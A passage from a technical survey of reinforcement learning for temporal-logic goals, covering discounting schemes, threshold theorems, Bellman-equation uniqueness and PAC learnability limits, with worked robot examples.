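The threshold theorem follows. For every finite MDP and goal, there is a number ζ′ below 1 such that, for any ζ above ζ′, a policy that maximises the chance of reaching t also maximises the probability of meeting the original goal. This holds because a finite product has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so if some of them are not optimal, there is a gap δ between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest. Once (1 − ζ)f is below δ for every policy, the extra chance of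 reaching t along the way is too small to close that gap.

### How close to 1 ζ has to be

Suppose a robot must keep visiting checkpoints forever and can choose between two routes. The first passes ten checkpoints and then reaches a dead end. The second leads to a loop containing a checkpoint with probability 0.5, and otherwise straight to a dead end.

| ζ | Chance of reaching t on the first route | Chance of reaching t on the second route |
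|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Actual chance of meeting the goal | 0 | 0.5 |

With ζ = 0.9, the robot takes the route that always fails. The ranking becomes correct at about ζ = 0.933, and the theorem guarantees a correct ranking when 10(1 − ζ) < 0.5, which means ζ > 0.95. If the second route worked only one time in a thousand, the same guarantee would require ζ > 0.9999.

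If some policy can meet the goal with certainty, any ζ works. That policy reaches t with probability 1, so every policy that maximises the chance of reaching t must also reach it with probability 1. A policy that might settle into a non-accepting set can't reach t with certainty, because it would take only a finite number k of accepting transitions on the way there, which leaves at least a ζᵏ chance of missing t on all of them. In the checkpoint example, if the second route never failed, its chance of reaching t would be 1, and the first route's chance of 1 − ζ¹⁰ would be lower for every ζ.

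In other cases, the designer has to choose ζ without knowing the threshold. As Chang and Bansal point out, the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner is supposed to work without, so nobody can certify a particular ζ in advance.

Hahn and colleagues also built a model called "deferred", in which any ζ should work in theory but a small one causes trouble in practice. It has 41 states and a single decision. Action *a* leads down a chain of accepting transitions into a region that has none. Action *b* leads down a chain without accepting transitions into a region where the agent can take accepting transitions forever. The right choice is *b*, which meets the goal with probability 1, even though the early accepting transitions all follow *a*. For each value of ζ, they ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged five runs.

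With ζ close to 0, the learner estimated the same value for both actions, so the policy chose between them at random and met the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated value of *a* fell. Once the learner could distinguish the two values, the policy's success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for *a* kept falling and reached its true value, 0, at ζ = 0.9999.

The theorem still holds, because *b* has the higher chance of reaching t for every ζ, but the difference can be too small to detect. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, an agent that chooses *a* misses t about once in a million attempts with ζ = 0.5 and 82% of the time with ζ = 0.99.

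Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. The learned success probabilities agreed with those from a model checker that had full access to each model. The models included the counterexamples to the Rabin method, along with a grid world and a traffic network from Sadigh and colleagues' paper. But in 19 of the 21 models the agent could meet the goal with certainty, so the tests provide little evidence about how hard it is to find a suitable ζ when the agent can't.

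### Rewards that arrive late

Setting ζ very close to 1 is the safer choice, but the agent then almost never receives a reward. With ζ = 0.9999, it needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach t. Even if every step of an 80-step episode is accepting, the episode ends in t less than 1% of the time. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) name this as the drawback of the method in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, because it requires long training episodes.

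Their remedy is to keep the final state but pay a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to t. The agent maximises its expected total reward without a discount. This ranks policies exactly as before. The agent can enter t at most once, and each accepting transition takes it there with probability 1 − ζ, so

chance of reaching t = (1 − ζ) × expected number of accepting transitions.

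The new reward is therefore the old one multiplied by 1/(1 − ζ). With ζ = 0.99, action A is worth 100 and action B is worth 100α, so the agent prefers A for every α below 1. Each visit earns the same reward as in the method that failed at the start of this section, but the discounting now depends on the number of visits instead of on time.

The totals vary a lot from run to run. With ζ = 0.99, a run that would otherwise go on visiting forever earns 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 99.5, because the final state can come after the first visit or after the five-hundredth. Hahn and colleagues also describe a version that has no final state and discounts only when the agent has just earned a reward. That version removes this source of variation, but the learning algorithm has to support a discount that changes from step to step.

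Another way to handle late rewards is to change the order in which the learner uses its experience. Chang and Bansal tested this on problems where the agent has to reach a target, which in one benchmark was at least 76 steps from the start. Ordinary Q-learning updates still gave the starting state a value of 0 after 280 million samples, although its true value was 1 and every episode had reached the target. When the learner stored each episode and applied the same updates from the last step back to the first, it found the right value within 215 samples. Ordinary updates move a corrected value back by only one state per episode, whereas a backward pass can carry it all the way to the start.

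### Reaching t without a discount

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing temporal goals to reachability as now standard. It also cites a 2022 result by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies. So a learner that discounts the reward at t, as most standard algorithms do, can bring the original problem back.

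In the choice between A and B, if the reward at t shrinks by a factor λ at each step, A is worth (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζλ²) and B is worth α(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζλ). With ζ = 0.99, the agent prefers B when α exceeds 0.55 if λ = 0.9, but only when α exceeds 0.99 if λ = 0.9999. The discount factor therefore has to be much closer to 1 than ζ, which is already close to 1. Kazemi and colleagues use average rewards instead, and report that their method was more effective on various benchmarks than competing methods based on discounting.

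Learning without any discount has a different problem. In an example from *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or try, which reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails for good. Both actions have value 1/2, since the agent can always try later. But the equation that a learner uses for waiting is

Q(wait) = max(Q(wait), Q(try)),

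and every number from 1/2 upwards satisfies it.

Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the agent's first try succeeds. If the learner averages the outcomes it has seen, Q(try) is now 1. The next time the agent waits, Q(wait) also becomes 1. Further tries bring Q(try) down towards 1/2, but Q(wait) can't fall, because the learner only ever updates it towards its current value or a larger one. The agent now strictly prefers to wait, so breaking ties at random, which was enough when the values were correct, no longer helps.

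The paper's remedy evaluates one policy at a time and uses a discount only to find the states from which that policy never reaches the target. For "always wait", the discounted value V satisfies V = λV, so V is 0. The learner then sets the undiscounted value to 0 and switches to trying, which is worth 1/2. It changes an action only if the new one is strictly better, so it doesn't go back to waiting when the two values are equal again. In practice, it treats any discounted estimate below a small cut-off as 0. With λ = 0.9, a target 50 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.01 would make it look unreachable.

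### Late and never in the two-state system

Now take the goal of eventually reaching state 1 in So and colleagues' two-state system. The automaton for this goal stays in "done" once the agent has been in state 1, so every step from then on is an accepting transition. With ζ = 0.99, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Chance of reaching t | Expected total with a reward of 1 per accepting transition | Average step at which the agent reaches t |
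|---|---|---|---|
| Go at step 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Go at step 11 | 1 | 100 | 110 |
| Go at step 1,001 | 1 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 | never |

The reduction distinguishes acting late from never acting as sharply as the original goal does, but it gives the agent no reason to act sooner. The 2020 remedy lets a learner see rewards earlier in training, but it doesn't change this, because the expected total reward is the same however late the first reward comes. "Stay" and "go" are still tied in state 0, so a greedy agent can still wait forever. The threshold theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only policies that attain the highest chance of reaching t, and an agent that waits forever reaches t with probability 0.

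For a recurring goal, the agent can also delay every later visit without penalty. Suppose it has to be in state 1 infinitely often and goes there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It reaches t with probability 1, so its policy is optimal by this measure. But after each visit there is a probability ζ that it needs another, and the wait for the next visit doubles each time. If ζ is at least 1/2, the average time to reach t is therefore infinite.

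## Discounting only when the goal is visited

Most standard learning algorithms need a discount to converge, but a single discount factor can favour frequent visits to accepting states over guaranteed ones. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses two factors in the product MDP, γ_B at accepting states and γ, which is closer to 1, everywhere else.

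| State | Reward | Factor applied to all later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other | 0 | γ |

An agent that is always in an accepting state earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, the most any policy can earn. An agent that never visits an accepting state earns 0.

We can also read the value of a policy as a probability. Suppose the run stops with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting state, which counts as a success, and with probability 1 − γ at each other state, which counts as a failure. The value is then the probability that the run ends in success. In the previous section, moving to the final state t worked like stopping in success, and there was no stopping in failure.

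### How fast the two factors approach 1

Let γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, and suppose a robot has to visit its dock infinitely often. It can choose a slow patrol that is certain to pass the dock once every 100 steps, or a gamble that puts it at the dock at every step with probability 60% and never gets it there with probability 40%.

Each round of the slow patrol has a 1% chance of stopping at the dock, which counts as success, and about a 1% chance of stopping during the other 99 steps, which counts as failure. The slow patrol is therefore worth about 0.51. The gamble is worth 0.60, so the robot chooses the gamble, which fails 40% of the time.

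To prevent this, Bozkurt and colleagues require that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Both factors approach 1, but γ must approach it faster than γ_B. For example, 1 − γ can be the square of 1 − γ_B. The table compares this choice with keeping 1 − γ at a hundredth of 1 − γ_B.

| γ_B | γ | Slow patrol | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.999999 (square) | 0.91 | 0.60 |
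| 0.9999 | 0.99999999 (square) | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.99999 (a hundredth) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999999 (a hundredth) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the ratio is fixed, the chance of failure in each round shrinks only as fast as the chance of success, so the robot keeps making the wrong choice no matter how close the factors are to 1.

Under the condition, the value of any fixed memoryless policy tends to its satisfaction probability. The proof follows the run through three cases:

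1. Suppose the run has settled into a set of states that includes an accepting state, and takes n other steps on average before it returns to that state. The value there is at least 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ)), which tends to 1.
2. If a successful run needs m steps on average to get that far, the wait multiplies its value by at least γᵐ, which also tends to 1.
3. If a failing run needs m′ steps on average to reach a set without accepting states, it earns at most 1 − γ_B^m′ on the way, which tends to 0.

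As with ζ, a finite product has a threshold for γ above which every optimal policy maximizes the probability of satisfaction. In the patrol example with the squared schedule, the threshold is about 0.99995. If the slow patrol passed the dock only every 1,000 steps, 1 − γ would have to be about 100 times smaller. A designer who doesn't know how long the gaps between visits are can't tell whether a given γ is high enough.

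Above the threshold, the scheme still gives the agent a small incentive to reach the goal sooner. In the two-state system with γ = 0.9999, "go" has value 1 and "stay" has value 0.9999, so an agent with exact values chooses "go" immediately.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in grid worlds where the robot slips sideways on 20% of its moves. In one task, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a different route that succeeds with probability 1. In the other task, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and tell an adult if the baby woke up. The product had 940 states, and learning took 100,000 episodes. These discount factors suit small grids, because a policy guaranteed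 to visit the goal every 100 steps has a value of 0.91, but one guaranteed to visit it only every 1,000 steps has a value of 0.50.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adapts the scheme to robots that must keep visiting several places. Its automaton tracks the places still to visit in the current round, so the robot can earn a reward at each place instead of only once per round. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses the same rewards, including the condition on the two factors, but smooths them so that a learner can follow their gradient.

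### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues set γ to exactly 1, so that visits to accepting states are discounted but the time between them is not. They call this *eventual discounting*. The slow patrol is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.60, whatever γ_B is. (Their reward is 1 per visit instead of 1 − γ_B, which multiplies every value by the same constant.) The scheme gives the same ranking of policies as the final state t with ζ = γ_B.

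Methods that discount only when the goal is visited deliberately ignore the length of the wait, because a Büchi objective doesn't limit it. The number of steps between visits is "irrelevant: we only require that the system does return". Any discount for waiting, however small, can outweigh a loss of probability if the gaps are long enough. With γ = 0.9999, a patrol that is certain to pass the dock once every million steps has a value of about 0.01, so the robot would prefer a 2% chance of being at the dock at every step.

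If the steps between visits are not discounted, an agent can wait longer and longer between visits without losing any value. Visiting the dock only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is then worth the full 1. The same schedule is worth about 0.12 if visits are discounted by γ_B = 0.99 and all other steps by γ = 0.9999.

Voloshin and colleagues also bound the error for any particular γ_B, whereas the earlier result only described the limit. As with t, only failing runs can push a policy's value above its satisfaction probability. The excess is at most log(1/γ_B), using the natural logarithm, times the average number of visits in those runs. If this average is at most m for every policy, then

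highest satisfaction probability − that of the learned policy ≤ 2m × log(1/γ_B),

provided that the learned policy maximises the value. With m = 10, the bound is 0.2 for γ_B = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ_B = 0.999. The factor of 2 isn't actually necessary, because the value never falls below the satisfaction probability, so the error goes in only one direction.

In a finite MDP, m is finite, but it may be infinite when there are infinitely many policies, as with continuous actions. Suppose a car has to drive round a circuit forever, and for every k there is a driving style that crashes on average once in k laps. Each of these styles is certain to crash eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But with γ_B = 0.99, a style that crashes once in 10,000 laps has a value of 0.99, which is higher than that of a style that drives forever with probability 0.95 and otherwise crashes on the first lap.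 Voloshin and colleagues write that such policies are indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe".

They point out that computers have finite precision, so the number of policies is finite in practice. This makes m finite, but m can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. In a continuous system, the agent may need infinitely many steps to settle into a set of states that it never leaves.

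Eventual discounting doesn't make rewards arrive any sooner, so Voloshin and colleagues add a way to learn more from each run. The designer knows the automaton completely, even if the environment is unknown, so when a robot moves from one room to another, the learner can work out what would have happened in every automaton state and store all of these experiences. For example, a robot that has to alternate between a yellow and a red zone can practise going from yellow to red before it has ever completed a round. This sped up learning in three of the four test environments, but not in the fourth, a driving simulator. Voloshin and colleagues mostly judged the final behaviour by looking at it, since nobody knows how to compute the satisfaction probability in continuous environments.

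### A state that can take any value

Learners usually find values through the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that this equation can have many solutions when γ = 1. Their example has three states:

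- In s₁, the agent chooses between action α, which leads to s₂, and action β, which leads to s₃.
- s₂ is accepting, and the agent stays there forever.
- s₃ is not accepting, and the agent stays there forever.

The equation for s₂ is V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂), whose only solution is 1. The equation for s₃ is V(s₃) = V(s₃), which holds for every number. The true value is 0, because the agent never receives any reward in s₃. But 2 also satisfies the equation, and a learner that has settled on that value will choose β and fail with certainty.

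In the previous section, the value of waiting could be any number from 1/2 upwards, because the agent could always stop waiting and try. In s₃ the agent has no alternative, so the value there has no lower limit either.

The two-state system has the same problem if we evaluate the policy "always stay". The equation for state 0 is then V(0) = V(0), which any value satisfies, so a learner may give the value 1 to an agent that never reaches state 1. The agents with the reflective oracle were wrong for the same reason.

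Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the only solution in either of two cases:

- γ is below 1. The equation for s₃ is then V(s₃) = γV(s₃), which only 0 satisfies.
- γ is 1, and the value is 0 in every *rejecting* component. This is a set of non-accepting states that the agent, under the given policy, never leaves and keeps revisiting.

For the second case, they first look only at the accepting states. If the agent always returns to one, the discount γ_B applies at least once between any two visits, which is enough to determine the values of the accepting states. Those values determine the values of the states in between. In a set of states that the agent never leaves, every value is 1 if the set contains an accepting state, and the condition makes it 0 otherwise. The values of all other states follow from these.

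### Starting from zero

To apply the condition directly, a learner would have to know where the rejecting components are. Xuan and Wang (2024) avoid this in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* by starting every value at 0. A state in a rejecting component earns no reward and leads only to other states in that component, so its value stays at 0 through every update.

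They then prove that the remaining values converge to the true ones if the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known. A single update may not reduce the largest error, because most states have no discount. But from every state outside the rejecting components, the agent has some chance of reaching either an accepting state, where the discount applies, or a rejecting component, where the error is already 0. The largest error therefore shrinks after enough updates.

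Their test case has three states, a, b and c, of which only a is accepting. The agent alternates between a and b forever, and c leads to b. With γ_B = 0.99, all the true values are 1, so the error starts at 1. The discount reduces the error first at a, then at b and then at c, so the largest error takes three updates to fall to 0.99. It then falls by 1% every two updates and drops below 0.01 after 919 updates in total.

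The general bound allows for much slower progress. If n′ is the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components, and ε is the smallest positive transition probability, then every n′ + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

1 − (1 − γ_B)ε^n′.

With ten such states, ε = 0.1 and γ_B = 0.99, this guarantees a reduction of only one part in a trillion every 11 updates. The theorem proves that the values converge, but the guaranteed speed is too low to be useful in larger models.

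Xuan and Wang leave open whether value iteration and Q-learning also converge. These methods change the policy during learning, and a new policy can create new rejecting components whose values are no longer 0. In the two-state system, suppose the learner has evaluated "go" correctly, so both states have value 1. "Stay" and "go" are then tied. If the learner switches to "stay", each update sets V(0) to itself, so it remains 1 even though the new policy fails.

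Resetting the value estimates to 0 after each policy change would reveal the failure, because V(0) would then stay at 0 and "go" would look better. Bozkurt and colleagues kept γ below 1 to ensure a unique solution, but even then a wrong value may take a long time to disappear. With γ = 0.99999, a value of 1 in s₃ takes about 460,000 updates to fall below 0.01.

### DeepLTL and the choice between probability and speed

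Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single policy to follow LTL instructions it never saw in training. They object that eventual discounting ignores efficiency, since for "eventually a" it gives the same value to every policy that reaches a, however many steps it takes. They therefore return to discounting every step, and accept that the agent may be less likely to succeed in exchange for being faster.

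The table shows what each method pays in the two-state system, with values scaled so that the best possible plan is worth 1.

| Plan | Every step discounted by 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go at step 11 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Go at step 101 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go at step 1,001 | 0.00004 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

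The first column gives the agent the strongest incentive to reach the goal quickly, but it values a very late success almost the same as failure. Eventual discounting fully distinguishes late success from failure, but gives the agent no incentive to reach the goal sooner.

Jackermeier and Abate expect their policies to "generally still achieve a high probability of formula satisfaction". In their example, the agent gives up certain success for a 99% chance of visiting the goal twice as often. But the same preference can lead an agent to accept a 40% risk of failure, as we saw with a single discount factor. How much probability of success the agent gives up depends on the environment, and the designer doesn't set a limit.

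DeepLTL first uses the automaton to list the ways of satisfying a formula. Each is a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid on the way. In training, the agent receives random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Given a new formula, it follows the sequence with the highest learned value. For a recurring goal, the sequence contains an infinite loop, which DeepLTL cuts off after a fixed number of rounds.

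Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods, GCRL-LTL and LTL2Action, on 16 complex tasks that an agent can complete in finite time. DeepLTL's success rate ranged from 86% to 100% across the tasks and matched or beat both other methods' rates on every one. It also needed the fewest steps on 13 of the 16. In one navigation task, for example, DeepLTL succeeded 92% of the time and took 303 steps on average, compared with 85% and 452 steps for GCRL-LTL and 60% and 424 steps for LTL2Action. On another task, GCRL-LTL took about half as many steps as DeepLTL (18 against 37) but succeeded only 64% of the time, while DeepLTL nearly always succeeded.

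On each of six recurring tasks, DeepLTL completed more rounds per episode than GCRL-LTL. Its averages ranged from 1.7 to 17.8, and GCRL-LTL's from 1.3 to 7.2. These counts measure speed, but they can't show whether an agent would continue forever, because every episode is finite.

The experiments also don't compare discounting every step with eventual discounting. Jackermeier and Abate describe a version of DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave testing it to future work, so we don't know how much more often it would succeed or how much slower it would be. A follow-up paper, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), defines the best policy purely by its average probability of satisfying the formula. Its main change is to describe each step of a task by a short logical formula, such as "a and not c", instead of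 a list of all the situations that count.

### Putting probability first and speed second

A designer can rank probability above speed instead of setting a rate of exchange between them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) considers only policies that satisfy the goal with probability 1, and chooses among them by minimising a list of costs in order of priority. Every step has a positive cost until the agent reaches the goal. If the first cost is 1 per step, the agent in the two-state system goes immediately, and the robot from the first section picks the door that opens on 90% of attempts. However, this is a planning problem for a known model, and it has no solution if every policy might fail.

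The average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues applies a similar ranking to an agent that learns from experience. If the separate reward is 1 for each visit to the dock, the robot prefers policies that visit the dock often, but it chooses only among those that are optimal for the original goal. Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting because learning becomes slow and unstable as the discount factor approaches 1, and because the differences between actions can become too small for a neural network to represent.

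The average used in their method ignores any finite delay, so it gives the agent no reason to reach a one-off goal sooner. The method also requires every state to be reachable from every other, which means the agent can achieve a goal of the kind they study either with certainty or not at all. It therefore never faces a choice like the one between the slow patrol and the gamble.

The effect of a discount can depend on when training episodes end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses agents that receive a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if they have met their goal. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the discount multiplies the reward for every success by the same γᴴ, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies. But if an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, earlier successes are worth more.

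Suppose γ = 0.99, and an agent can choose between certain success at step 100 and a gamble that has a 40% chance of succeeding at step 1 and otherwise fails. If episodes end early, the certain option is worth 0.37 and the gamble 0.40, so the agent gambles. If all episodes last 100 steps, the certain option is still worth 0.37, but the gamble is worth only 0.15.

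## Learning from samples when the goal has no deadline

The reductions with ζ and γ rank policies correctly once ζ and γ are close enough to 1, but how close they must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities. A learner that doesn't know those probabilities has to estimate them from trials. If the goal has no deadline, no fixed number of trials is enough for every environment.

Suppose a robot has to get through a stuck door eventually, and has two actions:

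- "Push" opens the door with an unknown probability p and otherwise changes nothing.
- "Ram" opens the door with probability 1/2 and otherwise jams it for good.

If p is positive, however small, a robot that pushes forever gets through with probability 1, so pushing is optimal. If p is 0, pushing never works and the robot should ram the door. So the robot has to find out whether pushing would open the door very late or never.

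Suppose the robot practises by pushing a million times, and the door stays shut. This is certain to happen if p is 0 and happens 99.9% of the time if p is one in a billion, so the robot has to choose its policy from the same record in both cases. Let x be the probability that, under this policy, it never rams a door that stays shut. If p is 0, the robot gets through with probability (1 − x)/2, which is x/2 below the best possible. If p is positive but small enough, a robot that would eventually ram a shut door almost always does so before pushing opens it. Pushing forever would succeed with probability 1, so the policy falls short of the best possible by about (1 − x)/2. The two shortfalls add up to about 1/2, so at least one is about 1/4 or more.

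A policy such as "push another billion times, then ram" doesn't avoid this, because p may be so small that a billion more pushes would almost certainly all fail too. The same is true for any number of practice pushes.

### Which goals are learnable with a guarantee

The usual standard for a learner is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer picks an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities.

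Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any history determine whether that history satisfies it. "X now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually X", "always X" and "infinitely often X" are not, so the impossibility result covers safety goals such as "always X" as well as liveness goals.

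Their proof uses a pair of environments. In each, the agent starts in a state g and wants to reach a state h. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. The environments differ only in which action does which. The right action reaches h with probability 1 in either environment, but any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. Until the learner has seen the agent leave g, it can't find a policy that is within ε of the best in both, for any ε below 1/2. From this, Yang and colleagues derive that the learner needs at least

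N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The number has no upper limit as p approaches 0.

To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for histories that they call *uncommittable*. For "eventually X", the history in which the agent waits forever is uncommittable because it violates the goal, but after any finite part of it the agent could still satisfy the goal. For "always X", a history in which X always holds is uncommittable because it satisfies the goal, but the agent could still violate the goal after any number of steps. Every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable history of at least one of these kinds. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments to match that history, which makes learning the formula as hard as learning to reach h.

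A finitary formula is learnable because the learner can treat it as a task of H steps with a reward of 1 for success, and algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for such tasks. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is therefore learnable, although the number of samples needed for the guarantee can grow as fast as the fourth power of the deadline.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing learners on the pair of environments, including some that use the rewards of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples the learners needed to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose steeply, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell how much training is enough.

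### Why discounted rewards can't replace "eventually"

Learners can have PAC guarantees for discounted rewards, so a faithful translation of "eventually" into such rewards would be very useful. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that there is none if the designer has to fix the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities. Their argument, adapted to an agent that can either wait at a door or take a quick route, goes as follows:

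1. Suppose first that the quick route always reaches the goal and the door never opens. The rewards must then favour the quick route by some margin.
2. Because of the discount, there is a step t after which all further rewards together are worth less than half this margin.
3. Now suppose that the door opens at each step with a positive probability, but one so small that the door is almost certainly still shut at step t. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, but its expected reward has hardly changed.
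4. Finally, give the quick route a small chance of failure. It still earns more than waiting, although only waiting is certain to succeed.

The argument holds even if the rewards depend on the agent's entire history. It doesn't contradict the threshold theorems for ζ and γ, because those thresholds depend on the transition probabilities.

For the robot at the stuck door, we can calculate where the discount leads to the wrong choice. With a reward of 1 for getting through, pushing forever is worth p/(1 − λ(1 − p)) and ramming is worth 1/2. The robot therefore prefers to push only if

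p > (1 − λ)/(2 − λ).

With λ = 0.99, it gives up on any door that opens on fewer than about 1% of pushes. With λ = 0.9999, the limit is about 0.01%.

Alur and colleagues also consider translations that change the environment, as Hahn and colleagues do by adding a final state. Alur and colleagues show that if each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one, no such translation into discounted rewards can guarantee that policies close to optimal for the rewards are also close to optimal for the goal. A small change in the transition probabilities changes discounted rewards only slightly, but raising p from 0 to one in a billion raises the probability that pushing forever succeeds from 0 to 1.

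In the same paper, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no learner has a PAC guarantee for all safety goals, and they say the result extends to reaching a target. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it identifies every LTL formula for which a guarantee is impossible.

### What a learner has to know in advance

Researchers have restored PAC guarantees by giving the learner one of several facts about the environment:

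- **The minimum transition probability.** Suppose the robot knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If p isn't 0, the chance that 2,995 pushes in a row all fail is then less than 5%. After that many failures, the robot can conclude that pushing never works, and ram the door.
- **The mixing time.** This is roughly how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.
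- **The expected conditional distance.** This is the average number of steps to the goal in those runs that reach it. For a robot that pushes until the door opens, it is 1/p, so an upper limit of 1,000 steps also rules out positive values of p below 0.001.

Each of these facts limits how late success can come in the given environment, even though the goal has no deadline. But a learner in an unfamiliar environment seldom knows these facts.

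Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger that runs within a time budget, then returns a policy and a limit on its error. In the worst case this limit is 1, which is uninformative.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

A learner can also guess the minimum transition probability and keep lowering the guess. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues does this for goals of reaching a target. In stage k, it sets three numbers to 1/2ᵏ: its guess for the minimum transition probability, the error it tolerates and the failure probability it accepts. It then goes through four steps:

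1. It runs the environment many times, mostly following the best policy so far but sometimes acting at random, and counts how often each action leads to each state.
2. It looks for end components, which are loops in which the agent can remain forever, and collapses each into a single state.
3. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the chance of success from each state.
4. It chooses a policy by taking actions with the highest upper bound.

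The bounds come from cautious estimates of the transition probabilities. If the learner has tried an action n times, it subtracts a margin

c = √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n))

from each observed frequency, where δ′ is the accepted chance that the frequency is off by more than c. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts at an action reached the goal and the other 700 reached a dead end. With δ′ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.051, so the estimates are 0.249 for the goal and 0.649 for the dead end. The remaining probability of 0.103 is unassigned. The lower bound treats it as failure and the upper bound treats it as success, so the action's value lies between 0.249 and 0.351.

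Loops prevent these bounds from meeting. Palasamudram and colleagues give an example in which the agent reaches the goal from the start state with probability 1/2, and otherwise enters a pair of states that lead only to each other. The upper bound for each state in the pair begins at 1, and each update copies it from the other state, so it never falls. The bounds for the start state therefore remain at 0.5 and 1, although the true value is 0.5.

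Collapsing the pair into one state solves this. The algorithm assigns 0 to staying in a loop that doesn't contain the target, and only actions that leave the loop can have a higher value. In the example, nothing leaves the loop, so both bounds at the start become 0.5. If there are ways out, the policy goes to the best one and takes it.

Unlike in Chang and Bansal's experiments, the learner finds the loops from its own samples. It accepts a set of states as a loop after trying each action that seems to stay inside at least

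ln(δ″)/ln(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

times without seeing the agent leave, where δ″ is the accepted chance of missing a way out. With δ″ = 0.001, this takes 108 attempts in stage 4 and about 7,070 in stage 10.

Suppose the stuck door opens on one push in a thousand. In stage 4, the learner assumes that any possible transition has a probability of at least 1/16. After 108 failed pushes, it wrongly treats pushing as a loop and rams the door. About 90% of learners would make this mistake. By stage 10, the assumed minimum is 1/1,024, which is below the true probability, and a learner that pushes 7,070 times will almost certainly have seen the door open.

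### From near-optimal to optimal policies

The algorithm's main guarantee is that, with probability 1, there is some stage after which it produces only optimal policies. The proof has three parts:

- Once the guess is no higher than the true minimum transition probability, a large enough number of runs in stage k gives a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- As in the threshold theorem for ζ, there is a gap between the best success probability of a memoryless deterministic policy and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is below this gap, a policy that close to the best must be optimal.
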